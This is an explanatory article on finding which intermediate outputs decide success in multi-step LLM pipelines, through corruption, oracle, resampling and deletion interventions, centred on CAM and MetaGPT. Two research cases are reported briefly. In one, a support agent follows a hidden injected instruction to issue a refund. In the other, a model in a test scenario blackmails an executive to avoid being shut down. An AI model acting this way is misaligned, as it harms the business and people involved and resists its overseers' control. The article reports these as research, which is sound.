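# Finding which intermediate outputs decide whether a multi-step LLM pipeline succeeds

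## What it means to find the deciding component of a pipeline

A multi-step LLM pipeline produces one answer through several calls to a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text in response to text. Later calls use what earlier calls wrote, and the user usually sees only the final answer. Any of the intermediate texts may be the reason a final answer is wrong. Even when the answer is right, some of those texts mattered and others made no difference. In attribution by intervention, a researcher finds out which texts mattered by changing one of them, rerunning everything that comes after it, and checking whether the result changes.

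A pipeline's modules are the parts that each have their own job. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) studies a customer-service pipeline with four modules. A query rewriter clarifies what the user wants, a planner splits the request into steps, a router picks the software tool to call next, and a response generator writes the reply. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework for writing software whose five modules are named after jobs at a software company. The product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document, and the architect turns that document into file lists, data structures and interface definitions. The project manager then assigns tasks, the engineer writes the code, and the quality-assurance engineer writes tests.

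An intermediate output is what a module writes for later modules. A module is upstream of another if its output feeds the other, directly or through modules in between, and the other module is downstream of it. An intermediate output usually has several features, which are parts that a researcher can change separately, such as the field in the architect's document that names the data structure.

### A running example

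Take a small code-writing pipeline with two modules. A user wants a Python function that receives a list of names and returns each name once, in order of first appearance. A planner reads the request and writes a plan with three features:

- R, the restated task: "return each name once, in order of first appearance"
- L, the programming language: "Python"
- D, the data structure: "a Python dict", a table whose keys stay in the order in which the program adds them

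A coder writes the program from the plan, without seeing the original request. Tests then call the function and compare its results with the correct ones.

If R is wrong and asks for alphabetical order, the coder cannot detect the error, and the program fails. If only L is wrong and names Java, the plan still mentions a Python dict, so the coder infers the right language and the program passes. If only D is wrong and names a HashMap, a Java structure, the plan still contains the word "Python", so the coder uses the Python equivalent. If both L and D are wrong, nothing in the plan indicates Python, so the coder writes Java and the tests fail.

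The program fails exactly when R is corrupted or when L and D are both corrupted. If r, l and d equal 1 for a corrupted feature and 0 for a sound one, this condition is r = 1 or l = d = 1.

### Traces, correctness and interventions

The trace of a run is its full step-by-step record. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) writes it as τ = (s₁, …, s_T), where each step holds an action and the environment's response, if there is one. The trace leads to a final answer y(τ), and a verifier V(y(τ), x) returns 1 if that answer passes the check for task x and 0 otherwise. This value is the run's end-to-end correctness. In the running example, the tests are the verifier.

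An intervention replaces one or more intermediate outputs with chosen values and reruns the downstream modules. Upstream outputs stay as recorded in the trace. Yoon and Kim write do(Mᵢ = v) for an intervention that sets the output of module Mᵢ to v, using notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation.

Both halves of the operation matter. Setting the value, instead of collecting past runs in which the value happened to be wrong, separates a feature from the company it keeps. A planner that misreads a request may well get R and L wrong together, and across a thousand traces a wrong L would then go with failure even where R did all the damage. Rerunning matters because downstream modules can absorb an error or make it worse. Someone who edits L to "Java" on paper would expect a Java program, while the rerun produces a working Python one. (The example assumes that the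 coder behaves the same way every time. Real model calls vary, so one rerun can mislead.)

### Breaking a success and mending a failure

Asking which component decided a pipeline's result can mean asking which outputs a success depended on or which outputs caused a failure. To answer the first question, researchers corrupt outputs in a successful run until it breaks. To answer the second, they correct outputs in a failed run until it passes. The two questions can have different answers.

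In the correct run, all three features are sound. Corrupting R alone makes the run fail. Corrupting only L or only D does not, so a researcher who tried only single changes would conclude that language and data structure are irrelevant. But corrupting L and D together also makes the run fail. A minimal failing set is a set of features whose joint corruption makes a correct run fail, when corrupting any smaller part of the set would not. This example has two such sets, {R} and {L, D}.

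This pattern simplifies a real one. *CAM* (Lyu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which ranks the importance of features in code-writing pipelines by corrupting them, searched for such sets in MetaGPT. The programming language was the only feature in just 21.2% of the sets that included it. The data structure was the only feature in 53.9% of its sets, so it depended less on other features than D does here.

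For a failed run the answer depends on what was wrong in it, and the failure rule allows five cases.

| Corrupted in the failed run | Correct R alone | Correct L alone | Correct D alone | Smallest corrections that mend the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | passes | – | – | R |
| R and L | passes | still fails | – | R |
| R and D | passes | – | still fails | R |
| L and D | – | passes | passes | L, or D |
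| R, L and D | still fails | still fails | still fails | R and L, or R and D |

L affects the outcome in only one of the two experiments. Corrupting L alone doesn't break the run with no corrupted features, but correcting L alone fixes the run in which L and D are both wrong. The opposite is true of R. Corrupting R breaks any correct run, but correcting R alone doesn't fix the run with three corrupted features.

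L and D also show why blame need not add up to one. Correcting either one alone fixes the run, so each looks fully responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes how, in any failure that needs two mistakes, each step seems fully to blame while the other stays wrong, but not at all to blame once the model regenerates the other.

Researchers studying the internals of single models found the same asymmetry earlier. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses activation patching, which overwrites some of a neural network's internal values with values from another run. Putting corrupted values into a clean run shows which values were necessary to maintain the behaviour. Putting clean values into a corrupted run shows which were sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other, which the paper explains using AND and OR gates. The running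 example contains both. L and D form an OR gate, because the coder needs a sound value from only one of them. Corrupting either one alone has no visible effect, but when only these two are wrong, correcting either does. R forms an AND gate with that pair. The program needs a sound R as well as a sound L or D, so correcting R alone in a fully corrupted plan changes nothing.

When a search corrects one thing at a time and leaves each correction in place, its result can also depend on the order of the corrections. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) works through this problem for the AND gate. In the run with three corrupted features, correcting R first changes nothing, so R is ruled out. Correcting L next makes the program pass, so L is identified as the cause. If L is corrected before R, R is identified instead.

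The starting point matters for successes too, because a correct run may already contain an error. If the planner wrote "Java" for L but the program was still correct because D contained a Python dict, that success depended on D, and corrupting D alone would break it. Another correct run of the same pipeline may depend on a different output.

Such hidden errors complicate the labelling of failures. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a collection of failed runs, each labelled with its decisive error, defined as the earliest action whose correction is enough to turn failure into success. In failed runs, it corrects one step after another, from the beginning, until a correction works. In successful runs, it injects a fault into a step and, if the run then fails, treats that step as the decisive error by definition. Suppose that two successive modules had written L and then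 D, that L was already wrong, and that the fault was injected into D. The label would go to D, but correcting L would also have made the run succeed, so under the stated definition the label belongs to L, the earlier step.

Many studies address only one of the two questions. CAM corrupts features only in runs that had succeeded. CausalFlow starts only from failures, and counts a step as responsible if at least one of three proposed replacements makes the run pass. Bonagiri and colleagues report single-step repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across four sets of tasks. They reran the later steps only for the programming tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, they predicted the outcome instead. Some of the unrepaired runs may be like the last row of the table, where no single correction is enough. In others, the three proposed replacements may have been poor.

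### Other ways of assigning blame

Developers often look for the cause of a failure in other ways. One is to read the trace or have an LLM read it, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that this doesn't show whether a visible flaw caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. Another is to remove a whole module and measure how far correctness drops. This doesn't show which part of the module's output mattered, since removing the planner, for example, removes R, L and D together. Unit tests check one module's output against a reference or a rule without running the rest, so they don't show how later modules will handle that output. Failures at this step can be common. In *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025) provoked failures in code-writing pipelines by rewording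 tasks without changing their meaning. They traced 75.3% of these failures to the handover from planner to coder, where the plans were often logically sound but short on detail.

### Why the answer matters

Finding the deciding component tells a developer what to fix. Shah describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the customer's order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and sends a polite confirmation. The tool call does the visible harm, but it only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier. Rewriting the confirmation, or the code that makes the call, would leave that faulty decision in place.

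Breaking and mending also inform different decisions. In the running example, the breaking experiments indicate where checks would help in future runs, first on R and then on whether L and D are both wrong. The mending experiments concern the current failure, and if L and D are both wrong, the developer can correct whichever is easier. Even a correct attribution does not settle how to repair the pipeline permanently. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark that scores diagnoses by rerunning the failed agent, note that an effective repair need not act on the earliest cause. Yoon and Kim found that adding examples of corrected mistakes to the query rewriter's prompt worked better than adding them to the router's, even though the router contributed most to the failures.

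How often does a faulty intermediate output decide the result in a working pipeline? Lyu and colleagues looked into this in *CAM* before applying their method. They drew 100 failed MetaGPT runs at random and examined each by hand for its root cause. In 83 of them a module had written a flawed intermediate output. Another 12 had reached the limit on iterations without a solution, and 5 had stopped before exploring enough. The researchers then corrected the flawed outputs by hand and reran the pipeline, and 78 of the 83 runs now succeeded. For the other 17 they restarted the pipeline from the phase where the trouble lay, which rescued 6. (They give the total of rescued runs as 82, although the three groups add up to 84.)

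This mending result shows that correcting those outputs was enough in 78 cases, but not whether correcting some other output would have worked as well. A person who corrects a plan by hand may also put more of the solution into it than the module would ever have written. Lyu and colleagues also don't report a placebo rerun, in which the same 83 runs restart from the same point with the flawed output left in place. Canale and Soulis subtract the result of such a rerun from every score, because a restarted agent sometimes succeeds without help. They cite a dataset on which unguided reruns repaired 6.90% of failures. At that rate, about 6 of the 83 runs would succeed by chance. Even at the rate among the 17 restarted runs, roughly one in three, only about 29 would. Some of the 78 successes may therefore be due to chance, but probably not most of them.

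## Choosing what to change and what to put in its place

To apply the intervention do(Mᵢ = v), a researcher has to choose what Mᵢ stands for, which can be anything from a whole module to a single sentence, and which text to use as v. Both choices affect which parts of a pipeline appear important, so two studies of the same pipeline can reach different results without either having made a mistake.

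### How large a piece to change

Developers most often switch off a whole module and compare pass rates. This requires no knowledge of what the module outputs, but it doesn't show which part of the output mattered. Some parts may have mattered even if the pass rate stays the same, since one field may have helped about as much as another did harm.

Removal can also stop the pipeline from running. Some pipelines have an orchestrator, a module that hands out subtasks and assembles the answer, and without it there may be no answer to check. Researchers sometimes score such a run as zero. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents that Matter* that this mixes the orchestrator's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. A module can then score as highly important just because the pipeline can't run without it.

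By changing one field at a time, a researcher can find out which line of the plan mattered. This requires outputs with separable fields, which MetaGPT's documents have but a free-form chat message may not. The plan can also end up contradicting itself, because the other fields stay the same. If the researcher changes L to "Java" but leaves D as "a Python dict", the rerun measures how the coder resolves the contradiction. A planner that had itself chosen Java would probably have named a Java structure too.

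Agents that decide what to do next often have no fixed fields or modules, so researchers change one step in the trace, which can be an action, a tool call, or a sentence of reasoning. If the steps are very small, they can all look irrelevant when changed one at a time. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) deleted or paraphrased single steps in a model's chain of reasoning and found no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases. The researchers took this as a reason to work with longer stretches. The chain as a whole may still matter a great deal, because its steps can back each other up, as L and D do in the running example.

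A pipeline can fail even when every field is correct, because a module left out something the next one needed. Researchers look for such losses by studying the interface, which is the information passed from one module to the next. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built pipelines for mathematics problems in which each later stage reads only what the previous stage wrote. They measured the loss in accuracy compared with runs in which every stage could also see the original problem. Then they rewrote only one stage's instruction. With gemma-3-12B on the MATH-500 benchmark, the loss was 4.5 points when that stage had to restate the quantities, the relationships between them and the question in prose, and 36.5 points when it had to list only the quantities and the question.

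Such a list can leave out the relationships even when every entry is right. Corrupting the entries one by one would show which numbers the later stages use, but it wouldn't reveal this omission. The loss also depends on how the receiving stage is instructed. In a four-stage version, Bu and colleagues told the next stage either to output only the expressions to compute or to reason step by step before writing them. The expressions-only instruction made the loss larger for 10 of 11 models. So a developer can't tell from the loss at an interface alone which side to rewrite.

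A message can have several readers, so the researcher must also decide which of them receive the changed version. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studies faults in the messages between agents by comparing matched runs. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between giving the same wrong information to every agent that reads the shared input and giving it to only one agent. The difference would matter in a pipeline with a tester. If the coder receives a corrupted R while the tester still reads the correct one, the tester can notice that the program sorts the names alphabetically. If both read the corrupted R, the tester may approve the wrong program.

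### How CAM divides up MetaGPT's output

*CAM* works at the level of fields. Lyu and colleagues listed the fields in MetaGPT's intermediate outputs and sorted them into four categories, which gave 12 features.

| Category | Features |
|---|---|
| Specification | problem statement; programming language; natural language of the documentation |
| Analysis | analysis of the requirements; comparison with similar problems; pool of requirements; breakdown of the requirements' logic |
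| Design | data structures; implementation approach |
| Dependency | required packages; list of output files; knowledge shared between modules |

Lyu and colleagues grouped fields by purpose because they wanted categories they could reuse for other pipelines. MetaGPT's own arrangement follows a standard operating procedure that other pipelines don't share. They tried the categories on Self-Collaboration, a code-writing pipeline with separate agents for planning, coding and testing, and mapped its subproblems to specification and analysis and its high-level steps to design.

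The next step is to draw a causal graph, with one node per feature and arrows for influence. Lyu and colleagues draw an arrow from one feature to another if the module that writes the second reads the output containing the first. The arrows therefore show where the workflow makes influence possible, and only the rerun shows whether a change actually travels along them. This rule puts no arrow between two fields in the same output, although when a model writes a plan from top to bottom, the language it names first may well affect the data structure it names next.

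The theory behind *CAM* requires a graph without cycles, but a pipeline can contain loops. For example, if MetaGPT's implementation phase reveals a missing detail, the pipeline may go back and revise the design document, so the design and the code influence each other. Lyu and colleagues therefore define each feature only by its final value in the trace.

This keeps the graph small but leaves out the history of each feature. If the first draft of a design led the engineer to choose bad function names, and a later round corrected the design but not the code, the decisive error is in a draft that the graph doesn't contain. The graph can also show influence in the wrong direction, because it counts a design as a cause of the code even when the modules revised the design to fit the code. If the corrupted value is inserted as the final version, it also skips any further revision, which is one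 way such a pipeline catches its mistakes. Some of the failed runs that Lyu and colleagues examined by hand had reached the iteration limit, and a graph without iterations can't represent that cause.

Yu and colleagues handle loops differently. They treat every call to an agent as a separate node and arrange the rounds of feedback in the order they ran. The design in round one and the design in round two are then different nodes, so there is no cycle. This keeps the history but leaves more nodes to test. It also becomes awkward if the number of rounds can vary. When a changed design lets the pipeline finish in two rounds instead of four, the last two rounds of the original run have no counterpart in the rerun.

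### Five kinds of replacement

Once the unit is fixed, the researcher needs something to put in its place. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes attribution as deleting, replacing or neutralising an event, rerunning what follows, and computing

ΔU(eᵢ) = U(τ) − U(τ[eᵢ → ∅])

where U(τ) is how well the original run did and the second term is how well the run does without event eᵢ. The formula uses the sign for "nothing", ∅, for all three operations. They are quite different operations, as the running example shows. Corrupting L and D together makes the coder write Java, and the tests fail. Deleting both leaves the coder with a task and no language. If the coder falls back on Python in such cases, the program passes. Under corruption the minimal failing sets are {R} and {L, D}, and under deletion only {R} remains.

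| What goes in | What the researcher learns | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A corrupted value | whether the run survives an error here | writing plausible errors |
| An oracle output | how much a correct output here would help | obtaining the correct text |
| A resampled output | how much hung on this particular draw | many samples, each with a rerun |
| Nothing | whether the pipeline can do without this | only the reruns |
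| Output from another model | whether that model would do this job better | the reruns and the other model's price |

*Corruption.* Lyu and colleagues replaced the original feature with an LLM-written version that was meant to contain a realistic error or misunderstanding but still read smoothly. The LLM received different instructions for each of the four categories. They rejected three simpler methods because random changes tend to produce nonsense, fixed rules are too rigid to cover many kinds of problem, and deletion removes information without resembling a plausible failure. They inspected a random sample of 100 of the LLM's errors and judged 99 to be realistic and coherent with their context. *Aegis* (2025) describes a similar method, in which an LLM introduces errors into successful runs by altering what an agent reads or tampering with what it writes.

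One miss in 100 is a good result, and even allowing for chance, the true rate of bad replacements is unlikely to be much above one in twenty. But the check only covered whether the errors look realistic, and the ranking is also affected by how severe and how frequent they are. If the instructions for design features produce more severe errors than those for dependencies, design will seem more important than it is. A realistic error can also be one that this pipeline hardly ever makes.

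*Oracle outputs.* Corruption says little about how much there is to gain from improving a module. For that, researchers supply a correct output and see how many more runs succeed. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, did this for an agent that repairs faults in large software projects. Using the reference solutions and their tests, they extracted five kinds of information:

- a test that reproduces the fault
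- the existing tests that must keep passing
- the places in the code that need editing
- the chain of function calls around the fault
- the functions that the repair should use

They added this information to the agent's instructions and told it to trust what it received. The test that reproduces the fault helped most, and the existing tests helped least. With all five, the agent solved at least 97% of the tasks in every combination of model and benchmark tested.

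An oracle output can make a step look more important than it is by giving away the answer. A test taken from the reference solution reveals what the grader will check, so Li and colleagues replaced the test code with a plain-language summary of the requirements, without any checks. The contribution fell by only 4%, which suggests most of the benefit came from a clearer statement of the task.

Oracle outputs can also overstate the gain from any real module. When Li and colleagues had agents produce the same information themselves, only 20.5% of the agents' tests fully reproduced the fault, and the agents found 48.2% of the lines that needed editing. When one model gathered the information and then used it to attempt the repair, success rose by at most 4% over the same model working in the ordinary way. A stronger model's findings helped more, and the five kinds of information kept roughly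 the same order of importance. In this case the oracle experiment was a fair guide to what to work on first, even though it overstated how much a developer would gain.

*Resampling* means having the same module, or the same model, write the output again from the same starting point. It doesn't require inventing an error or finding a correct answer, and the new text is always something the pipeline could have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to single sentences in a model's reasoning, with 100 continuations per sentence. The compute required limits the method to analysis after the fact.

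Resampling misses errors that a module always makes. If the planner misreads a request the same way every time, a new draw returns the same wrong R, and R appears to have no influence on a failure that it fully explains. At temperature zero, which Lyu and colleagues used, resampling would mostly return the old text because a model nearly always picks its most probable next word. Resampling can also exaggerate the importance of early steps because, as Shah notes, every later step is resampled too.

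Content that a researcher has replaced may also come back later in the run. Macar and colleagues define a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts needed to keep its content out. They studied a fictional scenario in which a model reads a company's emails, learns that an executive is about to shut the model down and is having an affair, and in some runs threatens to expose him. When they resampled each sentence and let the model continue from there, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When they counted only the continuations in which the content never returned, sentences that set out a plan stood out as important, while sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect. Replaced content can also return in a pipeline, when a coder regenerates what the planner no longer provides.

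*Deletion* requires no new text, and it tests whether the pipeline could run more cheaply without the deleted part. Lyu and colleagues rejected it as a way to simulate errors but later used it for this test. Deletion can understate the harm an error would do, because a later module may fill a gap sensibly where it would have followed a wrong instruction, as with L and D above. It can also overstate the harm, because a module may fail on an empty field only because it expects text there.

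To avoid rerunning the pipeline, some researchers ask an LLM to predict the effect of a deletion. Lu and colleagues compared such predictions with real removals on PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft. The predictions were wrong in 30 to 52% of cases, mostly because the LLM predicted success when the run failed.

A researcher can also keep a module's role and prompt but have a different model do the work. The module still produces an output, and developers face the same choice when they decide which model to use. However, the result depends on the substitute, and Lu and colleagues found that success didn't rise steadily with the size of the replacement model. A swap also changes everything the module writes at once, including its format and level of detail, so the researcher can't tell which change caused any improvement. The effect can also be small. When Lyu and colleagues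 switched the model for only MetaGPT's design stage, the pass rate changed by less than two percentage points on each of four benchmarks, rising on three and falling on one.

### Does the choice change the answer?

Lu and colleagues tested this directly by applying several kinds of change to the same agents. On PlanCraft, they measured how evenly importance was spread, from 0 (one agent has all of it) to 1 (all agents have the same amount). In systems where an orchestrator directed the other agents, evenness was 0.58 when they removed agents and 0.93 when they exchanged the agents' models, so importance looked more concentrated under removal. The pattern reversed in systems where the agents worked as equals, without an orchestrator, with 0.71 for removal and 0.47 for exchange. Much of what removal measures in orchestrated systems is therefore probably the need to have an orchestrator at all.

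Lu and colleagues used importance scores to pick one agent whose prompt they would improve. When the scores came from removing agents, the average success rate after the improvement was 44.2%. When they came from trying out improved prompts, it was 48.0% or 49.1%, depending on how the researchers combined the trials. The second method has an expected advantage because it tests the change it recommends. Still, the results show that the agent whose removal does the most harm may not be the one with the most room for improvement.

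Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, state the same dependence as a limitation of their work. Testing a whole trace takes on the order of T × |F| × N model calls, where T is the number of events, |F| the number of kinds of intervention and N the number of repetitions, so each additional kind of replacement adds another full round of tests. To avoid these reruns, they trained a small statistical model to predict which events a rerun would show to be important. It uses 13 properties that are quick to compute, such as an event's position in the network of messages. On types of trace it had not been trained on, its top five choices included on average 93% of the events that the reruns had marked as most important.

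All those reruns worked by removing an event. Cha and colleagues write that the labels "would change under correction, rerouting, swap, or flip interventions", and that the predictor would then need recalibrating, but they didn't measure how large the change would be. They also report that the ranking stays stable under alternative definitions of the reference. This is consistent with their warning about the labels if those definitions changed only how an effect is scored, for instance how much weight goes to the final answer and how much to the path towards it. They describe removal as fixed across all their experiments, which fits that reading. In that case, the stable ranking gives no reason to expect the same ranking from corruption or correction. The 93% is thus a success rate at predicting the effects of removal, and a developer who wants to know which event to correct would need new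 labels first.

### Replacements the pipeline would never write

A replacement value can be grammatical, plausible and wrong in the intended way, and still be something the pipeline would never have produced at that point. Macar and colleagues call a replacement on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it after the preceding text, and off-policy if not. They tested whether this difference matters in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns, into its reasoning. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from a different run of the same model. For comparison, they had the model write many candidate sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning.

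The effects of the three kinds of foreign sentence clustered near zero. The model's own sentences had larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail altogether. In the blackmail scenario, between 24.5% and 27.6% of the foreign sentences had no effect on the text that immediately followed, compared with 11.4% of the model's own. The shares that changed the model's plan were much closer, at 62.0 to 64.7% for foreign sentences and 67.4% for the model's own. Sentences from the same model in another run had no more effect than handwritten ones, so matching the model's style wasn't enough, and the sentence also had to fit the reasoning around it.

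This result comes from models reading their own reasoning, and it may be weaker in a pipeline, where a coder normally gets its plan from elsewhere and a foreign sentence is probably less out of place. Still, inserting a wrong plan from one run into another and seeing no change in the result is not enough to conclude that plans don't matter.

Copying the pipeline's typical mistakes isn't a complete solution either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that small models make in multiplication and a simple form of Sudoku, and wrote a program to imitate them. In multiplication, the program reproduced 99% of gemma-3's errors word for word at least once when it generated 10,000 errors for the same step. The researchers then trained models to notice and correct the artificial errors. Gemma-3 learned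 to recognise 83% of the artificial errors in multiplication, but only 20% of the natural ones. For another model, on Sudoku, the figures were 94% and 8%.

These models had been trained on artificial errors, which gave them an advantage with such errors that an ordinary coder module wouldn't have. But the gap shows that artificial errors can look realistic to a human reader and still affect a model differently from natural ones. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a model makes its natural errors in the particular situations that confuse it. In a pipeline where every module runs on the same model, as in most of *CAM*'s experiments, the request that confused the planner may also confuse the coder. The coder would then catch an artificial error in an easy plan but miss a natural one in a hard plan, and corruption experiments would make the plan look less important than it is.

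Unrealistic replacements can also exaggerate an intermediate output's importance. Almost any pipeline fails if the plan describes a completely different task, but this is of little use to a developer whose planner never makes errors that large.

One remedy is to collect a module's own errors on the same task. The researcher runs the planner many times on one request, keeps the plans with a wrong R, L or D, and uses those as replacements. This preserves combinations of errors that tend to occur together. For example, a planner that assumes the task is in Java will usually name a Java structure as well, so the test covers {L, D} as it would really arise. However, this method requires many extra calls and gives the researcher less control over which feature changes. It may also find no errors if the module is nearly always right. The researcher can then still write an error by hand to test its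 effect, but would need to report separately that several hundred draws never produced it.

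## Choosing which combinations of outputs to change

After choosing the features and their replacement values, the researcher decides which features to corrupt together. Corrupting them one at a time isn't enough, because in the running example this finds only R and misses the pair of L and D.

Testing combinations as well would reveal the pair, but their number grows quickly. Three features have seven combinations, counting single features, and a researcher can easily run them all. In general, n features have 2ⁿ − 1, which comes to 4,095 for the 12 features that Lyu and colleagues defined for MetaGPT. They left out combinations of more than five features, which they considered too hard to interpret and act on. This still leaves

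12 + 66 + 220 + 495 + 792 = 1,585

combinations for every programming problem. One run of such a pipeline can use up to 10,000 tokens, the word fragments in which LLM providers measure text, so testing all of them could take almost 16 million tokens for one problem. CAM's budget is 100 runs per problem, and single features and pairs alone would use up 78 of them.

### Precedents in ordinary debugging

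Programmers faced the same difficulty long before LLMs. *Yesterday, My Program Worked. Today, It Does Not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes how a new release of the debugger GDB stopped working with Zeller's graphical front end. The release had changed 178,000 lines, and a combination of changes might have caused the failure. Zeller calls it interference when changes that each work alone cause a failure together, as L and D do.

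His method, delta debugging, starts with all the changes applied and splits them in half. If one half causes the failure alone, the method continues searching within that half. If neither does, the failure depends on changes from both, so the method searches each half in turn with the other still applied. This takes fewer than two tests per change, or under 24 runs for 12 features.

Delta debugging's speed depends on two assumptions. The first is monotony, which means that adding changes to a failing set never makes it pass. The subsets of a passing set therefore also pass and don't need testing. The second is that only one set of changes is responsible for the failure. The running example is monotone but has two responsible sets. Delta debugging would split the changes into R and {L, D}, find that R fails alone, and stop. Zeller recommends undoing the change, here R, and searching again,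 which would find {L, D}. CAM needs every minimal failing set of a problem because its ranking uses all of them.

Proving that a set is minimal also takes many tests, because every subset must be tested, as Cleve and Zeller (2000) point out in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*. Their version of delta debugging guarantees only that removing any single change from the set it finds makes the failure disappear. It needs at most n² + 3n tests for n changes, and often far fewer. In one case, it took 39 tests to reduce 95 user actions that crashed the Mozilla browser to three.

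Dubslaff, Weis and colleagues (2022) looked for every minimal set at once in *Causality in Configurable Software Systems*, which studies programs whose options users can switch on or off. They define a cause as a selection of options that guarantees some effect, such as a crash, but no longer does if any option is dropped from the selection. They show that these causes correspond to prime implicants, which are the minimal conditions that make a logical formula true. In the running example, the prime implicants are "r = 1" and "l = d = 1", which match the two minimal failing sets, as they always do in a monotone system.

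To compute the causes, Dubslaff and colleagues need a complete list of which configurations show the effect. They could work with more than 16 million configurations for one system because analysis tools and statistical models supplied many of the results, so they did not have to run each one. No comparable tool predicts what an LLM will do with a corrupted plan, so a researcher would need all 4,095 reruns for each problem.

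### How CAM searches

CAM starts with single features and builds up to larger sets, which is the opposite direction from delta debugging. It runs this search for each problem that the pipeline has solved.

1. Corrupt each feature alone and rerun the pipeline. If the run fails, that feature is a minimal failing set by itself.
2. If the run passes, compare all the other features with their original text. Those whose meaning has changed form the influence set of the corrupted feature.
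3. Go on to pairs, then to sets of three, four and five. At each size, begin with the combinations that seem likely to influence the most other features.
4. Skip any combination that contains a known minimal failing set.
5. If a combination makes the run fail, check that no smaller part of it does, and record it. If the run passes, measure the combination's influence set and skip all combinations of the same size that lie entirely inside it.
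6. After ten misses in a row, move on to the next size. Stop altogether after 100 runs.

Lyu and colleagues define the influence set of a combination S as

E(S) = { f outside S : sim(f, f′) < 0.5 }

where f is a feature's original text and f′ its text after the corruption of S. The similarity score comes from Sentence-Transformer, a tool that converts texts into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Because later modules can absorb an error, only a rerun shows how far a change has travelled.

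Step 3 needs a combination's influence, but measuring it would take a run, and the search is meant to limit the number of runs. CAM therefore estimates the influence by merging the influence sets already measured for the combination's parts. If corrupting one feature changed the data structure and corrupting another changed the list of files, CAM estimates that corrupting the two together will change both.

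In the running example, R, L and D are all in the same output and only the coder reads them, so their influence sets are empty. The search first corrupts R alone, and the run fails. It then corrupts L alone and D alone, and both runs pass. It skips {R, L}, {R, D} and {R, L, D} because they contain R. The only combination left is {L, D}, so the search tries it and records it, ending after four runs instead of seven.

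Skipping larger sets that contain a smaller failing set saves many more runs in MetaGPT. If four of the 12 features fail alone, only combinations of the other eight remain, and there are 210 with two to five members, compared with 1,573 for all 12. This rule can't lose a minimal failing set as long as every run is judged correctly, because a set that contains a smaller failing set isn't minimal. But a chance failure would wrongly mark a harmless feature as failing alone and remove it from every later combination. Delta debugging has the same weakness because its classical form assumes that a test always gives the same result. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) develops versions for tests that don't.

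### What the search can miss

The rule about influence sets in step 5 is less secure. Lyu and colleagues reason that corrupting S already disturbs every feature in E(S), so corrupting only some of those features would disturb the pipeline less and couldn't cause a failure if corrupting S hadn't. This resembles monotony, which says that if corrupting a set doesn't cause a failure, corrupting any of its subsets won't either. But the rule goes further because E(S) and S have no members in common, so applying it means ruling out features that the search hasn't corrupted in that run.

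This argument can fail because the similarity score only detects that a text has changed in meaning, and a changed text can still be right. The argument would work if every feature in E(S) had become at least as wrong as a deliberate corruption would have made it. Suppose an analyst module runs before the planner in the running example and writes two notes, on how long the list of names will be and where the names come from. When the researcher corrupts both notes, the planner changes L from "Python" to "version 3.12, standard library only" and D from "a Python dict" to "a Python list, plus a set of the names already seen". The coder still writes Python, and the program passes. If both similarity scores are below 0.5, the search then skips {L, D}, even though {L, D} is a minimal failing set.

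Downstream features can also change in a coordinated way, because the same module rewrites them from the same input. A coder may succeed with a design that is different but coherent, and still fail when two parts of the design contain unrelated errors. So a pass after an upstream corruption is weak evidence that the run would also pass if the researcher corrupted the downstream features separately.

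The sets that this rule loses consist of features that later modules write, such as parts of the design. The search order also makes these features less likely to be tested. Those written just before the code have few other features downstream, so their influence sets are small and their combinations come late in the queue. Ten misses in a row can end the search through combinations of that size before it reaches them. Yet a feature that the coder reads directly may matter a great deal, even if it influences no other feature.

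Lyu and colleagues tried several limits on the number of misses in a row. The search found 659 minimal failing sets on average with a limit of five, 839 with ten, 823 with 15, 825 with 20 and 715 with 25. They chose ten as a good balance. The number probably fell at 25 because the budget was only 100 runs. If no combination fails, the search takes 12 + 4 × 10 = 52 runs with a limit of ten, 92 with a limit of 20 and 112 with a limit of 25, so with the highest limit it probably ran out of runs before it reached the larger sizes. The budget may also explain why the number stayed about the same between ten and 20, so that plateau isn't good evidence that the search had found nearly every set.

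A researcher can't reliably save many of these runs by corrupting all the features that passed individually at the same time, because errors in a pipeline may cancel out. For example, the data-structure field and the interface definitions might both name the same wrong type, and the coder might then write a consistent program that passes, even if either error alone would have caused a failure. If pipelines were monotone, meaning that corrupting more features never turned a failure into a pass, a pass with all those features corrupted would show that no combination of them could cause a failure, and one run would replace 40.

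Testing every combination on a few problems would show most directly how many sets CAM misses. For a problem in which four features fail alone, this would take 222 runs, a little over twice the usual budget. Lyu and colleagues don't report such a test, so their counts of minimal failing sets are best read as lower limits.

### The experiments and the check against human rankings

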